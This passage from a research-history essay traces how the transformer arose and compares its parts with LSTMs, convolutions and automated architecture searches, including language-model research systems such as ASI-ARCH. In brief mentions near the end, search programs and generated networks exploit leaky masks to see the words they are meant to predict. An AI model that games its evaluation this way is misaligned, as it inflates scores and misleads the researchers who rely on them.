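Papers on other designs from that autumn discuss the transformer or credit it as an influence. Shen and colleagues' September paper on the sentence encoder DiSAN discusses it as very recent work. DiSAN recovers word order with masks, one letting each word attend only to earlier words and another only to later ones. In October, Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Graph Attention Networks* that the transformer had inspired them to apply self-attention to graphs, such as scientific papers linked by citations. Each paper in such a graph attends to itself and the papers directly linked to it.

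In November, Wang, Girshick and colleagues (2017), in *Non-local Neural Networks*, approached self-attention from image processing. Their starting point was non-local means, a classical filter that averages pixels from all over an image, giving more weight to those with similar surroundings. They wrote the general operation as

yᵢ = (1/C) Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ) g(xⱼ)

where f scores a pair of positions, g produces the vector to average and C makes the weights comparable. If f is the exponential of a dot product between two learned projections, and C is the sum of the scores, this is the transformer's attention, as they pointed out. The old filter could therefore have led an image researcher to self-attention without any work on translation. But Wang and colleagues already knew the 2017 paper, so their derivation does not show that anyone would have taken that path.

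| Design | Date in 2017 | What attends | Several heads? | Layers of attention | Cites the transformer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighborhood attention | 21 March | Toy blocks | Yes | Repeated, mixed with convolutions | No |
| Transformer | 12 June | Words | Yes | Six in each half | |
| VAIN | 19 June | Chess pieces, footballers, balls | No | One | As concurrent work |
| Temporal convolutions, first version | 11 July | Nothing | No | None | No |
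| DiSAN | September | Words | No, but separate weights for each vector entry | One in each direction | Yes |
| Graph attention network | October | Linked items, such as papers | Yes | Stacked | Yes |
| Non-local network | November | Places in a video | No | One, five or ten, among convolutions | Yes |

Two independent groups developed versions of self-attention within three months of the transformer, and one version had several heads. Neither group used it to build a language model or translator. If the Google team had given up after its first results, someone else would probably have tried self-attention on text before long. But these papers don't show how soon they would have stacked it and trained it well enough to beat an LSTM.

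### Later judgements

Karpathy, who published Bahdanau's email about the origins of attention, credits the 2017 team with keeping attention, deleting the rest of the network and adding several new ideas. This describes the decision to drop recurrence well but overstates how much the team deleted, since much of the transformer is not attention. The team did add several new ideas; according to the footnote, Shazeer alone proposed three new parts. It is hard to say how much each part contributed because they were introduced together, along with a new version of the code.

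When The Batch asked Shazeer where he finds inspiration for new ideas, he answered, "Mostly building on old ideas." He was talking about his work in general, but of his three contributions to the transformer, the scaled dot product fits the remark better than the multiple heads or the sine-wave position encoding. He added that he looks for more efficient ways to compute things, having wasted much of his first few years in deep learning on methods that could never work because they needed too much computation. A preference for efficiency would be easy to give to an automated researcher, and in 2017 it would have favoured self-attention over recurrence before anyone had trained a model.

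Uszkoreit's view is close to Shazeer's. In an Ars Technica interview excerpted in *While Google Slept* (2024), he says that the team built on a long series of earlier works, some by its own members and many by others. He finds the story that a single paper started everything appealing but probably inaccurate. The earlier papers support his account of where the transformer's parts came from, but they do not explain why it was his group that combined them.

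*You Could've Invented Transformers* (Gwern, 2025) goes furthest in making the design look obvious. Gwern proposes a tutorial that would lead from the simplest language models to the transformer, with each step fixing a fault in the one before. It would begin with n-grams, which are counts of short word sequences, and then replace the words with vectors. Next, a convolution would slide over the text, and dilation would let it cover a wider span. The next model would mix all positions at once, but with the same learned weights for every text. Dynamic convolutions would make the weights depend on the words, but only within a small window. In the last big change, each word would compute its own weights for every other word, using queries, keys and values. Position vectors, extra heads and normalisation would follow.

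Gwern calls the move from dynamic convolutions to queries, keys and values the "single trickiest step", and suggests a detour through "hard" attention, which picks out one item at a time. Researchers did take such a detour with the memory networks of 2014 and 2015. But they reached queries, keys and values mainly through work on translation and question answering, where it was clear what to search for and where. This took about three years and many small changes. By early 2017, researchers had already published the step that Gwern finds hardest, so the Google team had much less left to work out than Gwern's hypothetical route suggests.

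Gwern presents the route as a teaching device and says that researchers found the transformer through a huge amount of trial and error. Some of the route's steps did not exist in 2017. Dynamic convolutions date from 2019, and MLP-Mixer, which mixes all positions with fixed weights, dates from 2021. The route also depends on each new model predicting text better than the last. In practice, self-attention brought small or mixed gains, and then the Google team's first translator only equalled an LSTM. A program that kept a change only when the score went up might have dropped self-attention several times before reaching the version that succeeded.

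Sakana AI allows for this problem in its September 2026 announcement of a group for speculative research. The company warns that a new approach may look worse at first, and it wants its researchers to be free to fail. The early transformer is a fair example, though it looked no better than existing approaches rather than worse. Jones argues that the transformer owed its existence to a research freedom that its success has since stifled, and this also fits much of the testimony. Uszkoreit could keep promoting an idea that his collaborators had moved on from, people from different teams could join him, and managers seldom asked for progress reports.

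Other parts of the story fit Sakana AI's approach less well. The company wants to spare its researchers the pressure to raise benchmark scores, but the transformer's designers measured their work by BLEU and found the final version while rushing to meet a deadline. Polosukhin came to the project with a product that needed faster answers. Sakana AI also advises people to do only research that would not happen without them, but Duan and Hoshen were working on similar mechanisms in the same months. The freedom that mattered most was narrower than the one Jones describes. For some months in 2016 and 2017, the team could keep working on a translator that had not yet beaten the standard one.

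## Experiments since 2017 on which parts mattered

After 2017, other researchers replaced self-attention with recurrence or convolution while keeping the rest of the translation model unchanged, a test missing from the transformer paper. They also gave LSTMs the parts and training methods introduced with the transformer.

### An LSTM with the transformer's methods

Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, started from Google's LSTM translator of 2016. Two of the transformer's designers, Jones and Parmar, were on the team. They added layer normalisation, label smoothing, a learning rate with warm-up, and four attention heads, which still used the additive score. They also gave the encoder six two-way LSTM layers instead of one, and switched to synchronous training, in which all the processors finish their share of a batch before the weights change. They called the result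 RNMT+ and compared it with their own versions of the newer designs. Multiplying the number of processors by the training time gives the processor-hours:

| System | French BLEU | Processor-hours | German BLEU | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional translator | 39.49 | 14,016 | 25.01 | 640 |
| Transformer, base | 39.43 | 1,440 | 27.26 | 272 |
| Transformer, big | 40.73 | 1,920 | 27.94 | 768 |
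| RNMT+ | 41.00 | 3,840 | 28.49 | 1,280 |

The 2016 system had scored 38.95 in French and 24.67 in German. The improved LSTM, RNMT+, gained 2.1 and 3.8 points and scored slightly higher than a transformer with about the same number of weights. Each score is an average over the later part of one training run, which doesn't show how much a second run would differ, so the French lead of 0.3 may be chance. RNMT+ still took more processor-hours to train than the transformer, twice as many in French and 1.7 times as many in German.

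Some of the borrowed methods were essential. Neither system trained stably without layer normalisation. Without synchronous training, the LSTM's French score fell to 39.68 and the transformer did not train stably. Going back to a single attention head lowered the LSTM's score by 0.6 points and the transformer's by 0.9. A good part of the transformer's lead over LSTMs in 2017 therefore came from using newer methods than the LSTMs did, although one of those methods, multi-head attention, was itself a new part of the transformer.

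### Swapping one part at a time

Domhan (2018), in *How Much Attention Do You Need?*, came closer to isolating self-attention. Domhan, a researcher at Amazon, wrote a small language for describing translators as chains of building blocks, so that he could change one block and leave the others as they were. All the models had the same training settings, and each score is the average of three runs. Starting from a recurrent translator, he added the transformer's parts in turn, with these results from English to German:

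| Model | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Recurrent translator, one attention step with one head | 23.8 |
| Add several heads | 24.4 |
| Add position vectors | 24.1 |
| Add layer normalisation | 24.0 |
| Add attention to the source in every decoder layer | 25.5 |
| Add feed-forward networks | 26.7 |
| Replace recurrence with self-attention, giving the transformer | 27.6 |

Self-attention contributed 0.9 of the 3.8 points, or about a quarter. In a similar series that began with a convolutional translator, it contributed 0.7 of 3.7. The two most useful additions, attention in every decoder layer and the feed-forward network, had both appeared in print before the transformer.

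These shares depend on the order of the steps. Several heads added 0.6 points to a model with one attention step but only 0.3 to a model with attention in every layer. They also depend on the data. From Latvian to English, self-attention beat the final convolutional model by 2.1 points, two-thirds of the gap. On a small collection of 200,000 sentences from TED talks, the scores were nearly equal, at 25.4 for the transformer, 25.3 for the final convolutional model and 25.1 for the final recurrent one.

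Domhan also replaced self-attention in one half of the transformer at a time. In the decoder, recurrence lowered the German score from 27.6 to 27.4, and convolution left it unchanged. In the encoder, recurrence lowered it to 27.2 and convolution to 26.6. Even a decoder with nothing in place of self-attention scored 25.3, although the only information it received about the translation so far was the last word and its position. Chen and colleagues had likewise found that a transformer encoder with an LSTM decoder scored higher in French (41.12) than an LSTM encoder with a transformer decoder (39.92).

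A translation decoder can work without much memory of its own output because it can attend to the source sentence at every step. Most large language models consist of a decoder alone and have no source sentence. Translation was therefore an undemanding test of self-attention in the decoder, which later became the more important half of the transformer.

### Convolutions that change their weights

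At Facebook, Wu, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Pay Less Attention with Lightweight and Dynamic Convolutions*, built a convolution that computes new weights for each word instead of using the same ones throughout:

w = softmax(W xᵢ)

yᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ xᵢ₊ⱼ

Here xᵢ is the vector of the current word, W is a learned table, and j runs over the positions in a window around that word. Each layer has 16 such sets of weights, much like attention heads, and the windows widen from 3 words in the first layer to 31 in the upper ones. The weights depend only on the current word, so in the first layer "bank" gives the word just before it the same weight whether that word is "river" or "savings". Self-attention sets the weight by comparing the two words. Because this method skips those comparisons, its computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

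This dynamic convolution scored 29.7 from English to German, against 29.3 for the best self-attention model, and both scored 43.2 from English to French. That self-attention model was a transformer about the same size as the big model of 2017, which had scored 28.4 from English to German, so better training accounted for much of the progress since then. In a closer comparison on development data, self-attention and dynamic convolution both averaged 26.9 over three runs, and the convolution translated about 20 per cent faster. A version with fixed weights scored 26.6, and a plain convolution with a window of three scored 25.9.

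Self-attention also scored 26.9 when the team limited it to windows of similar width, which counts against the idea that it succeeded in translation by linking very distant words in one step. The Facebook team also cited an earlier study, *Why Self-Attention?* (2018), as having cast doubt on its ability to make such links. But a window of 31 words covers most sentences, and the decoder still used ordinary attention to the source. In a language-modelling test with no source text, dynamic convolution reached a perplexity of 26.67 and self-attention 26.73. The test data were single sentences in shuffled order, so neither had much long context to use.

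### Results that did not carry over

Two years later, dynamic convolution did far worse in another lab's tests. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), including Shazeer, rebuilt dozens of proposed changes to the transformer at Google. They trained each version on web text and tested it on several language tasks, and separately trained it to translate from English to German. On translation, dynamic convolution scored 17.03 BLEU, compared with 26.62 for their standard transformer.

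A change from slightly ahead to almost ten points behind probably reflects the setup more than the idea. Narang and colleagues kept most training settings the same for every design, arguing that a useful change should not need special tuning. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new code, and the six who replied all found it correct. They also tried 25 new configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two improved on its first result, and none matched the standard transformer.

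Most of the changes brought no real benefit. The exceptions were mainly small adjustments, such as a different non-linear function in the feed-forward network or a simpler normalisation, and designs that had more weights or ran more slowly. Several other exceptions came from the code library that the team was using. Narang and colleagues concluded that improvements often fail to transfer from one implementation to another. An automated researcher with a single code library and one set of training settings would have the same problem, and might reject a good design because the settings suited another design better.

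Translation scores can understate the value of content-based self-attention. The "random" Synthesizer, which replaces it with attention weights that do not depend on the words, scored 26.44 BLEU on translation, only 0.2 less than the standard transformer. But after training on web text, it scored 54.3 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, where the standard transformer scored 71.7. Its loss at predicting missing text was also higher, at 2.01 against 1.84.

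Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at the Chinese company Tencent with 19 newer changes and models of 1.2 billion weights. Only two changes produced a statistically significant gain after correcting for the number of tests. One of them failed to train stably in all three attempts with 3 billion weights. The other, a version of the softmax that sets low outputs to exactly zero, raised average accuracy on 12 tasks from 48.3 to 49.2 per cent.

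Replacing the softmax was much more harmful. One variant applied a sigmoid function to each score separately, so the attention weights no longer had to add up to 1. Its loss rose by only 2.4 per cent, but its accuracy fell by 16 points. Ranking designs by loss alone would have put this one close to the standard transformer. Zhao and colleagues also used fixed settings, so some of the designs that failed might have worked with better ones.

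### An advantage that grows with scale

The translation experiments compared designs on single sentences. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) compared LSTMs and transformers trained on passages of web text, each 1,024 word fragments long. The LSTMs predicted early fragments as well as transformers of equal size, but predicted later ones less accurately. This helps explain why a good LSTM could perform about as well as a transformer in translation, where most texts end before the difference becomes large.

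The transformer's depth, width and number of heads mattered much less. With the number of weights fixed, varying them over a wide range changed the loss by only a few per cent. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Many other choices would therefore have worked about as well as the 2017 team's six layers and eight heads.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how the advantage over LSTMs changes with the amount of computation. They trained small language models, with between 1.6 and 29 million weights, and fitted a curve to the best results of each design:

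loss = 1.9 + A C^(−α)

C is the number of operations used in training, and 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α, which determines how fast the rest of the loss shrinks as C grows, was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern transformer. To reach the same loss as the transformer, the LSTM needs more computation by a factor that grows as C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's computation. Each tenfold increase in C nearly doubles this factor.

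| Point of comparison | Computation the LSTM needs, relative to a transformer |
|---|---|
| Loss of 5.3 | 7.9 times |
| Loss of 4.4 | 29 times |
| Typical budget of 2017, extrapolated | About 77 times |
| Typical budget of 2023, extrapolated | 352 times |

The last figure is for a transformer with older parts and a less efficient balance between model size and data. Restoring four older components, including the wave formula for positions, changed the transformer's exponent only from 0.093 to 0.089. A design close to the original therefore already improved faster with scale, and most later refinements added a roughly constant benefit.

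The extrapolations are uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 3,360-fold gain from all the improvements between 2012 and 2023, but changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter can lower that figure to 485 or raise it to 35,860. They may also have underrated the LSTM. It had only one layer, though one did better than two in their tests, and the training signal travelled back only 32 text fragments. They acknowledge that a more thorough search for good settings might have narrowed the transformer's lead.

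The factor of 77 is not directly comparable with the result for RNMT+, which matched the big transformer using about twice the processor time. RNMT+ had multi-head attention to the source sentence, whereas the LSTM in the scaling study had no attention. The factor of 77 therefore measures the benefit of the whole transformer over a recurrent network without attention, and is weak evidence of how much self-attention adds to a recurrent network that already has attention.

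### What small experiments can miss

Most researchers, human or automated, try ideas on small models first. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an innovation whose benefit grows with scale may look modest in these experiments, and that some designs might even perform worse than others on small models but better on large ones. A search that starts with small models could therefore discard the best design before testing it at a larger size.

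In their own measurements, the transformer was well ahead of the LSTM even at the smallest scale. It needed about 10¹⁵ operations to reach a loss of 5.3, which would take one of the processors used in 2017 less than two minutes at the speed Vaswani and colleagues assumed. The LSTM would take about 14 minutes. A search that got the details right could have revealed the difference in an afternoon.

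Getting the details wrong could have hidden the transformer's advantage. If a poor learning rate wasted nine-tenths of a transformer's computation, the transformer would need about 1.3 times as much computation as the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, but only about a third as much to reach 4.4. It would fail a very small test and pass one with about a hundred times as much computation. A similar problem may have held back the Google team's first translator, which only equalled an LSTM. To avoid such mistakes, an automated researcher would have to tune each candidate separately and compare how fast the loss falls as the models grow, which takes far more computation than ranking many designs at one size.

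### Recurrent rivals in 2025 and 2026

Recurrent models have since improved a great deal, partly by returning to ideas from before 2017. The xLSTM, a successor to the LSTM, can store its memory in a table of outer products, as fast weight networks did. The Mamba models keep the step from one position to the next simple enough to compute in parallel during training, as the quasi-recurrent network of 2016 did. All these models have a fixed-size memory, so the computation needed to produce the next word does not grow with the length of the text.

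The developers of xLSTM and Mamba report that these models now match or beat transformers of moderate size. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues compared models of 80 million to 7 billion weights and found that the xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformer for the same computation. Hochreiter, who co-invented the original LSTM, was a co-author. According to *Mamba-3* (2026), the best version of that model, with 1.5 billion weights, was 2.2 percentage points more accurate than a transformer on a set of language tasks and 1.9 points more accurate than its predecessor, Mamba-2.

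These results show that mechanisms other than self-attention can model language well at a scale of billions of weights. They are weaker evidence about recall, the ability to find a particular item earlier in the text, because a model can have a low average loss or a good average score and still recall poorly. *Physics of Language Models* (November 2026) tested recall directly with models of 8 billion weights trained on a trillion word fragments. For a fair comparison, the researchers equalised features such as the size of the recurrent memory and the share of weights in the feed-forward layers. All three families of recurrent models they tested recalled less reliably than transformers of the same size, as expected given that recurrent models have a fixed-size memory.

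Many developers now use full attention in only some of a model's layers. The other layers use either a linear recurrent memory or attention limited to a window of nearby words. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) lists Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, gpt-oss and Kimi-K3 among the released models with this design. These hybrids can still handle long texts, but the purely recurrent and convolutional models that the paper reviews have a limited ability to use long contexts or have demonstrated it only on artificial tasks. Those models also have fewer than 15 billion weights.

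## What automated architecture search found, 2016 to 2021

While some Google Brain researchers were inventing the transformer, the group was also trying to automate the design of neural networks. In architecture search, a program proposes, trains and scores designs from a set fixed in advance, called the search space. People and programs at the same company were therefore searching for better sequence models in the same months. This makes a partial natural experiment, because the programs had far fewer designs to choose from than the people did.

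### Searching inside a recurrent cell

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) appeared seven months before the transformer. In its method, a controller, which is a small LSTM network, writes the description of a design one choice at a time. The system builds and trains that network, then tests it on held-out data to determine the controller's reward. Choices that earn more than the recent average become more likely. For language, the reward was usually 80 divided by the square of the perplexity, so a perplexity of 80 earned 0.0125 and a perplexity of 100 earned 0.008. If the recent average was 0.010, the controller became more likely to produce the first design again and less likely to produce the second.

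In the image-recognition search, the controller tried 12,800 designs, with 800 networks training at a time on 800 graphics processors. The best design had an error rate of 3.65 per cent, close to the 3.46 per cent of the best network designed by people.

For language, the controller designed only the inside of a recurrent cell, which is the formula that turns the current word xₜ and the previous hidden state hₜ₋₁ into the new state hₜ. The formula was a tree. Eight steps each combined xₜ with hₜ₋₁, and seven more merged the results in pairs until one vector was left. Two of the first eight steps might be

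a₀ = tanh(W₁ xₜ + W₂ hₜ₋₁)

a₁ = ReLU((W₃ xₜ) ⊙ (W₄ hₜ₋₁))

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. At each step the controller chose between addition and multiplication, then picked one of four functions (tanh, sigmoid, ReLU or no change). Eight options at each of 15 steps give about 35 trillion cells, and the ways of attaching an LSTM-style memory raise the total to about 6 × 10¹⁶. The controller tried 15,000 of them.

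Zoph and Le's best cell reached a perplexity of 62.4 on Penn Treebank, where the best earlier model had reached 66.0. Some of that gain came from size, because the new model had 54 million weights and the earlier one 24 million. With 25 million weights, the new cell reached 64.0. The cell's first few steps looked much like an LSTM's. Zoph and Le also put the cell into Google's 2016 translator without changing its attention, and the English-to-German score rose by 0.5 BLEU. The base transformer later beat that translator's published score by 2.7 points.

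This search could not have found the transformer, even by testing all 6 × 10¹⁶ cells in its space. Each cell's only inputs were the current word, the previous state and the memory, but self-attention needs the vectors of all the words together. In a further experiment, Zoph and Le enlarged the space by adding maximum and sine functions, and got comparable results.

Zoph and Le's controller already used attention itself, but it had no way to propose attention for the networks it designed. In the image search, the controller had to decide which earlier layers to connect to each new one, and it used Bahdanau's additive score to compare its current state with its own earlier states. A sigmoid turned each score into the probability of making that connection, so the controller never used the scores to average vectors. Zoph and Le cited Bahdanau's paper for the idea and thanked Łukasz Kaiser, later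 one of the transformer's designers, for his help.

Searches soon took much less processor time, but those for language still covered a narrow range of designs. *DARTS* (2018), published a year after the transformer, lists several searches for image-recognition cells, including one that took 2,000 days of processor time and a newer one that took half a day. In its own language experiments, *DARTS* still searched for recurrent cells, with operations chosen to follow Zoph and Le's.

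### A search that started from the transformer

*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) describes the first architecture search for sequence models without recurrence. People had already shown that such models worked. The search space allowed an encoder of six blocks and a decoder of eight, each block with two branches. For each branch, the program chose an input, a normalisation, a layer type, an output size and a non-linear function. These choices allowed about 7 × 10¹¹⁵ models, including the transformer.

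The search space already contained the transformer's main parts. Its layer options included attention with 4, 8 or 16 heads and a layer that let the decoder attend to the encoder. After early trials, So and colleagues also required every model to have an unbroken residual path and attention to the encoder, and for most of the search they required layer normalisation.

The search worked by evolution. The program kept a population of 100 models, picked 30 at random and copied the best one, changing each of the 156 entries in its description with a probability of 2.5 per cent, or about four changes per copy. It trained the copy, added it to the population and removed the worst of another random 30. To save computation, it gave further training only to models that scored above the population's average. In the main search, more than 13,000 of 15,000 models failed the first of these tests. The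 whole search used about as much computing as 270 of Google's AI chips provide in five days. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) puts the cost at up to $150,000, compared with about $1,250 for a run of a newer method.

The winning design had wide convolutions in the lower part of each block, while the upper part was almost identical to the transformer's. Its average scores from English to German, over 10 to 15 training runs, were slightly higher:

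| Approximate size | Transformer, BLEU | Evolved Transformer, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million weights | 21.3 | 22.0 |
| 60 million weights | 27.7 | 28.2 |
| 210 million weights | 28.8 | 29.0 |

The gain shrank as the models grew. A deeper version set a record of 29.8, just above the 29.7 of Facebook's dynamic convolution. Of the changes tested individually, repeating the decoder's block four times instead of three helped most.

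Searches that started from the transformer found better models than searches that started from random models. So and colleagues ran three of each, with 6,000 models in each search. The best models averaged a perplexity of 4.50 when the search started from the transformer and 5.23 when it started from random models. An unmodified transformer had 4.75, so the random searches did worse than the design published in 2017, even though they could use multi-head attention and had several good design rules built in.

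That result probably makes the task look somewhat harder than it was, because every candidate trained with settings chosen to suit the transformer, and the hurdles could eliminate a model that was slow to improve. Even so, 6,000 models are a tiny sample of the search space.

### Learning algorithms from school mathematics

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) went to the other extreme and did not include neural networks among the building blocks. Each program had three functions, which set up the memory, made a prediction and learned from the answer. All three started empty, and evolution filled them with instructions from a list of 65 operations, such as adding two numbers, taking a sine or multiplying matrices. The list contained no derivatives, so the search had to discover gradient descent.

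Good programs were rare. On the simple task of fitting a straight line, about one random program in ten million matched a standard method. On harder tasks, the share could be as low as one in 10¹². Evolutionary search did better than random sampling because it could build on partial successes.

In one experiment, the programs had to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights. When there was only one network, evolution wrote that network's weights directly into the program. With 100 different networks, this shortcut no longer worked, and evolution produced a two-layer network and correct code for training it by gradient descent. Real and colleagues had made the search easier by allowing only the operations such a network needs and by fixing the length of each function. They acknowledged that choices like these favour known algorithms.

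A second experiment removed most of this help. It ran on 10,000 processes for five days, with each processor core testing between 2,000 and 10,000 programs a second. The programs had to tell apart small images of two kinds of object, such as two kinds of animal or vehicle. The best program got 84.1 per cent right, compared with 82.2 for an ordinary two-layer network. This program used several techniques that people had already invented, including averaging the weights during training. It also computed its output as a · (W b), where a and b were two noisy copies of the input. Luong's "general" attention score has the same formula, though here it was used to classify images rather than compare words.

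Evolution also produced training methods. A falling learning rate appeared in all 30 runs when the programs had little time to train, but in only 3 of 30 when they had more. The transformer depended heavily on its learning-rate schedule, and these runs showed that evolution could discover part of such a schedule unaided.

AutoML-Zero could not have produced a transformer. Each example was a single vector, so there was no sequence to attend to. The programs had no loops or function calls, so evolution would have had to discover every layer of a deep network separately. Real and colleagues pointed out that the search space could not even express convolution.

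### Small improvements to a finished design

*Primer* (So et al., 2021) combined the two approaches. Shazeer, who had contributed the transformer's multiple heads, was on the team. The search assembled programs from basic operations such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication. Self-attention was not one of these operations, but the search could build it from them.

The team again started the search with copies of the transformer, which they considered necessary. In training, 78 per cent of random programs as long as a transformer broke down numerically within five minutes. In a small comparison, searches that started from random programs made no progress, but they ran for only ten hours on ten chips, so they are weak evidence of what a long search could do.

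The main search tried about 25,000 programs, at an average of 1.1 chip-hours each. Two of the changes it found accounted for most of the benefit. One squares the output of the ReLU in the feed-forward network, so an input of 3 gives 9 and an input of −2 still gives 0. The other applies a narrow convolution to the queries, keys and values, replacing each number with a weighted sum of the numbers in the same position at the current word and the two words before it. If the numbers at three successive words are 4, 2 and 6 and the learned weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, the new number at the third word is 4.5.

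The resulting model, with about 540 million weights, matched the perplexity of T5, an established Google transformer, after 3,800 chip-hours of training instead of 15,700. It needed half as much computing as a transformer with more modern parts. These are large reductions for two such simple changes, which people could easily have tried. The evolved program also contained steps with no useful effect, such as multiplying some vectors by −1.12.

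*AutoBERT-Zero* (2021) likewise assembled new forms of attention from mathematical operations, in a search space designed for attention layers. None of the searches described here found self-attention without being given it.

### A later search that reached attention

*Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations* (Woehrle, Ericsson and colleagues, November 2026) described searches that began without any known design. They followed a set of rules for combining basic operations, including copying a table of vectors, multiplying by learned weights, adding, applying a softmax and multiplying two tables together. Each search tried 1,000 candidates. Every model they found related the positions of a sequence to one another through some variant of self-attention, often the linear kind that is equivalent to a fast weight memory.

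The rules of the search make this less surprising. Making three copies of a table of word vectors, transforming each with learned weights and multiplying the results together gives linear attention. Convolution was the only other way to mix positions. The team had also added one operation to allow more attention-like behaviour, and the program automatically applied the mask that hides later words. Before the masking worked properly, bugs in it leaked information about the next word through certain combinations of operations, and every time the search found architectures that used the leak.

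The models did well on small problems. Predicting Shakespeare's plays one character at a time, they averaged a perplexity of 6.11, compared with 6.14 for a standard transformer. On a larger set of children's stories they did badly, with a perplexity of 18.4 against the transformer's 9.0. Woehrle and colleagues attribute this to the crude search method and the longer training that this task needs. The search found the mechanism but did not produce a design that could replace the transformer.

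### What the space allowed and what the computers could cover

Woehrle and colleagues argue that narrow search spaces kept automated search from discovering self-attention before people did. This is clearly right for 2016, since no amount of computing would have let Zoph and Le's controller search outside the recurrent cell. But the search spaces in the Evolved Transformer and Primer did include the transformer, and searches that started from random points still found nothing as good.

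Widening a search space brings in more good designs but makes them a smaller share of the total. AutoML-Zero could search a wide space because each test took a fraction of a millisecond, but testing a language model takes far longer. If good designs were as rare as one in 10¹² and each test took 1.1 hours, as in the Primer search, a thousand chips would need about 125,000 years to find one by random sampling. Evolutionary search would shorten this, but nobody has measured by how much.

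The 2026 result suggests that a well-chosen search space can avoid most of that computation. The search tested a thousand candidates, many of them tiny, while Zoph and Le tested 15,000. Google probably had enough computing power to run such a search in 2016, if someone had written down similar rules. But the people who wrote these rules already knew about transformers, and the rules allowed every position to combine directly with every other, which was a large part of the original idea.

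The allowed changes also determine how far apart two designs seem. *On the Anatomy of Attention* (2024) represents networks as diagrams and gives rules for redrawing them. These rules lead from Bahdanau's translator to self-attention in a short series of changes, and the decisive one feeds the input sequence into the queries. The paper presents this as an illustration, and its rules too came after the transformer. Researchers who can write any code, including the language-model systems of 2025 and 2026, are not limited to a fixed set of changes, but they still have to decide which ones are worth testing.

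## Language models as architecture researchers, 2025 and 2026

A language model can describe a change to a neural network in ordinary words and write the code for it, so nobody has to list the permitted operations in advance. In 2025 and 2026 several groups built research systems around this ability. A typical system gives the model the code of a working network, the results of earlier experiments and sometimes a selection of published papers. The model proposes a change, explains why and edits the code. Ordinary software then trains the new network and measures its performance. The model reads the scores, notes what seems to have worked and proposes the next change.

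Whether a language model's research idea produces a valid result depends partly on which model writes the code. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 propose and code 50 ideas for each of two problems. The ideas gave a valid result 84 per cent of the time on one problem and 90 per cent on the other. When GPT-5 coded Claude's ideas, the figures fell to 42 and 78 per cent. A system can therefore lose a good idea because the coding model fails to implement it.

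A high score can also come from a mistake. During development, Si and colleagues several times got networks whose attention gave them access to the words they were supposed to predict. To prevent this in the final test, the team made each network predict one word at a time, with the later words not yet in its input.

### ASI-ARCH

In July 2025, a group based mainly in Shanghai made the most ambitious claim for such a system in a paper titled "AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery", after the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The revised version, *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), describes ASI-ARCH, a system that ran 1,773 experiments on linear attention using about 20,000 hours of processor time.

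ASI-ARCH started from DeltaNet, a linear transformer with the 2021 writing rule that lets the memory correct what it stored earlier. For background knowledge, the team condensed about 100 papers on linear attention into roughly 150 entries, each describing an algorithm, its history and the situation it suits. After each experiment, a language model summarises the new design's weaknesses, and the system retrieves the three entries most relevant to them.

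The system keeps a pool of the 50 best designs so far. For each new experiment it picks one of the top ten to modify and shows the model four others for variety. One check rejects proposals that merely repeat an earlier idea, and another looks for faults such as a missing mask. The system then trains a small version with 20 million weights and calculates a score:

fitness = ⅓ [σ(improvement in loss) + σ(improvement on benchmarks) + judge's mark]

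Here σ is a sigmoid, which keeps any one large improvement from dominating the score. The judge is another language model, which rates each design for novelty, efficiency, complexity and elegance. On the judge's ten-point scale, the team set DeltaNet at 5 and Gated DeltaNet, a published successor designed by people, at 10. Even a radical design therefore could not be rated higher than Gated DeltaNet.

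Of the 1,773 designs, 1,350 beat DeltaNet and passed the other filters. The team tested about 150 of these with 340 million weights, and 105 achieved what the paper calls state-of-the-art results. Five of them went on to a larger test with 1.3 billion weights and 15 billion word fragments of text. The middle columns show average accuracy in per cent:

| Model | Eight tests used in the search | Six new tests | All 14 tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
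|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 | 17.00 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 | 16.84 |
| Mamba-2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 | 16.66 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 | 15.77 |
| HierGateNet | 56.59 | 45.40 | 51.79 | 16.65 |
| ContentSharpRouter | 56.44 | 45.19 | 51.61 | 16.05 |
| PathGateFusionNet | 56.62 | 44.63 | 51.48 | 16.18 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | 55.74 | 44.93 | 51.11 | 16.26 |

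The best new design scored 0.97 points higher than DeltaNet and 0.63 points higher than Mamba-2, which beat DeltaNet by 0.34. On average, the five designs gained 0.77 points over DeltaNet on the tests used in the search and 0.29 on the new ones. Xu and colleagues take the gain on the new tests as confirmation that the designs did not simply fit the search's own tests. The result partly supports that conclusion, but the drop suggests that selection inflated the gain on the search's tests.

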